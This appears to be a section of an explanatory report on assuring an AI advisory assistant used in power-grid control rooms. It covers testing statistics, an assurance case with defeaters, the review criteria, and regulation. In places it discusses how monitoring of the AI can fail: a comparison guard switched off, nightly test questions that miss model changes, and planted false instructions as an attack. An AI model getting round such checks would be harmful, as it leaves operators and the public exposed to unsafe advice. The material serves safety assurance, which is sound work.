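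### How much testing can establish

Suppose an AI fails on a share p of its tasks. The chance that n independent tasks all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need so many trials that a system with failure rate p would pass them all only 5 per cent of the time:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so n = ln 20 / p ≈ 3 / p.

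This is the reason for the 3,000 clean decisions needed in shadow mode to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000. An assistant that gives 50 recommendations a day would need these periods without a single failure:

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free trials needed | Time at 50 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 days |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 months |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 20 months |
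| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 16 years |

One failure during testing raises the requirement from 3 / p to about 4.7 / p. If the vendor replaces the model, the count has to start again unless someone can show that the old results still apply. Bloomfield and Rushby give failure rates below one in a billion per hour as an example of what critical systems may need. Showing that by testing alone would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years.

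Even a successful test supports less than it may seem to. If someone knows nothing about the failure rate beforehand and treats every rate as equally likely, then after 3,000 tasks without a failure they should still put the chance of at least one failure in the next 3,000 at about 50%.

The trials also have to resemble real use. If 1 request in 500 involves a dangerously stale note, a random sample of 3,000 requests would contain about six such cases. If the assistant handles all six correctly, we can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails on fewer than 39 per cent of them. (The 3 / p rule is too rough for such small samples, so this figure comes from the exact formula.) Planting 300 stale notes in a simulator would be much better, since handling them all correctly would bring the bound down to about 1 per cent.

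Bloomfield and Rushby concluded in 2024 that external tests, such as random testing and attempts to provoke bad behaviour, give "very low confidence". Researchers have since learned more about what happens inside models, but a utility that can only send questions to a vendor's server still has to rely on external tests. Their main remedy is a guard of the kind used in runtime assurance, so that the safety of the whole system does not depend on knowing the model's failure rate precisely.

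### An assurance case for the control-room assistant

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It divides its main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Bloomfield and Rushby add defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine the argument if true. Before anyone approves the system, its developers must answer every defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

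For the grid assistant, the main claim might be that using the current version to advise on planned line outages at this utility does not make it more likely either that fewer than two lines supply the town or that a line is live while a crew works on it. The claim is specific to a version, a use and a place, so evidence from another utility cannot support it without further argument. The table sketches the next level, with invented evidence.

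| Smaller claim | Evidence | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant cannot operate breakers or edit notes | Engineers tried both from its account and failed | An update adds a connection nobody has tested |
| It withholds advice when notes and live breakers disagree | It did so for all 300 stale notes planted in the simulator | A breaker sensor is wrong, or someone has switched the comparison off |
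| Operators reject much of the bad advice that remains | They rejected 35 of 100 wrong recommendations planted in training | They were more alert because they suspected a test |
| If the town depends on one line, staff notice and restore a second within minutes | Timed drills on six shifts | All the drills took place in mild weather |
| Staff notice when any of this changes | Change records and a nightly set of test questions | The vendor changes the model and its answers to those questions stay the same |

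A reviewer should then ask whether the main claim could be false even if all five smaller ones are true. It could be if planners copy the assistant's summaries into their own studies, because the study an operator runs as an independent check will then contain the same mistake. The case therefore needs a sixth claim, that the planning studies use live data.

A rough calculation helps to show which doubts matter. Suppose the assistant gives 50 recommendations a day and 1 in 500 relies on a dangerously stale note, or about 37 a year. If the comparison with live breakers misses 1 in 100 of these and operators accept 65 per cent of those it misses, they act on dangerous advice about 0.24 times a year, or once in four years. Now suppose someone switches the comparison off for one month each year because it blocks too much good advice. Operators would act on about two dangerous recommendations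 that month, making the yearly total roughly nine times as high. A written rule on who may switch the comparison off would therefore do far more good than a modest improvement in the model. These estimates assume that the comparison and the operators fail independently, which they would not if both relied on the same faulty breaker sensor.

### How assurance cases go wrong

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, AI assurance can address the wrong risks, use methods too weak for the risks it does address, or fail to explain its claims to the people affected. They trace most of the difficulty in critical systems to the early steps. They say no modern aircraft accident has come from software that failed to meet its safety requirements. Instead, the requirements were wrong or missing, as with the 737 MAX, where Boeing did not deal properly with the failure of a single sensor.

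This is a problem for a vendor that sells one general model to everyone, because the vendor does not know the settings in which customers will use it. The US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and approves software only as part of a particular aircraft. Similarly, a vendor's certificate for the assistant would give a utility some evidence of quality, but the utility would still have to identify the hazards in its own use of the assistant.

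Bloomfield and Rushby consider complacency and confirmation bias the main dangers in writing a case. People who want to deploy a system collect evidence that it is safe and stop looking. To counter this, reviewers should ask how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. By that test, a year without a blackout is weak evidence, and the 300 planted notes are much stronger, because an assistant that ignored live breakers would have failed on them immediately.

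Reviewers also need to separate each measurement from the conclusion it is used to support. The engineers observed the advice disappear in a simulator. The conclusion that it will also disappear in the real control room follows only if the real breaker data arrive as quickly and accurately as the simulated data.

Bloomfield and Rushby have long experience with safety cases, but they don't compare similar systems built with and without them. A safety case can also become one of the empty rituals that Kroll and colleagues warn about. Small utilities would find it easier to reuse a common template and focus on the doubts specific to their site.

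### The five criteria of the CSIRO review

Thapa and colleagues propose five criteria for judging AI in critical infrastructure, which could organise the evidence in an assurance case:

- Detection-to-containment time, which a utility can measure in drills.
- Explainability and interpretability. An operator should at least be able to see which note the advice relies on and how old it is.
- Robustness against attack, for example when someone plants false instructions in a document.
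- Control of supply-chain risk, including knowing which model the product uses and hearing about updates in advance.
- Incident response, meaning that staff can contain the AI, keep the evidence and restore the service.

Thapa and colleagues chose these because much AI-security research assumes conditions that operators lack, such as transparent models and testing away from the live system. Operators usually run the service continuously and depend on products they cannot inspect.

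The criteria reflect the review's focus on security, and none directly measures how often the AI is wrong when nobody is attacking it, how quickly it goes stale, or how often supervisors catch its errors. Explainability deserves less weight than its place on the list suggests, because explanations can make wrong advice more convincing. An operator using the list should add the rate of undetected errors and a test of running the service without the AI.

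### Binding rules or voluntary guidance?

The best argument for binding rules is that an operator or vendor does not bear all the costs of its failures. When a blackout hits a town, hospitals and shops lose money too. No rule required Boeing to tell the regulator about its test pilot's ten-second response. Binding rules also help small utilities, which cannot negotiate with a large vendor for records or notice of updates. Some direct evidence that rules work comes from Norsk Hydro, whose power plants escaped the 2019 ransomware because Norwegian regulations required them to be separate from the company's IT platform.

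Critics reply that detailed rules can be expensive to follow and still fail to address the danger. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She considers this year's changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has only bought time. EU lawmakers cited a heavier compliance burden than expected as a reason for the amendment. Strict duties could also discourage operators from using AI that prevents outages, or encourage vendors to call a product an assistant to avoid those duties. Agencies can revise voluntary guidance much faster than a law, which matters when models change every few months.

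The critics are probably right about rules that depend on classifying AI products. The Commission's two anomaly detectors suggest how hard these products are to classify, and the grid assistant could do serious harm while falling outside the rules. The critics' case is much weaker against rules about the service itself. TOP-010 requires operators to know when their alarms have stopped, which will make as much sense with next year's models as it did in 2018.

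Regulators could write similar rules for AI without waiting for the EU's technical standards. An operator would have to keep an independent shutdown system where one is needed, prove each year that it can run the service without the AI, and report serious AI failures. Vendors would have to give notice of updates. Guidance could cover the choice of drift test and model type. Small utilities would need money for the yearly test, and someone would have to decide whether customers or taxpayers provide it.
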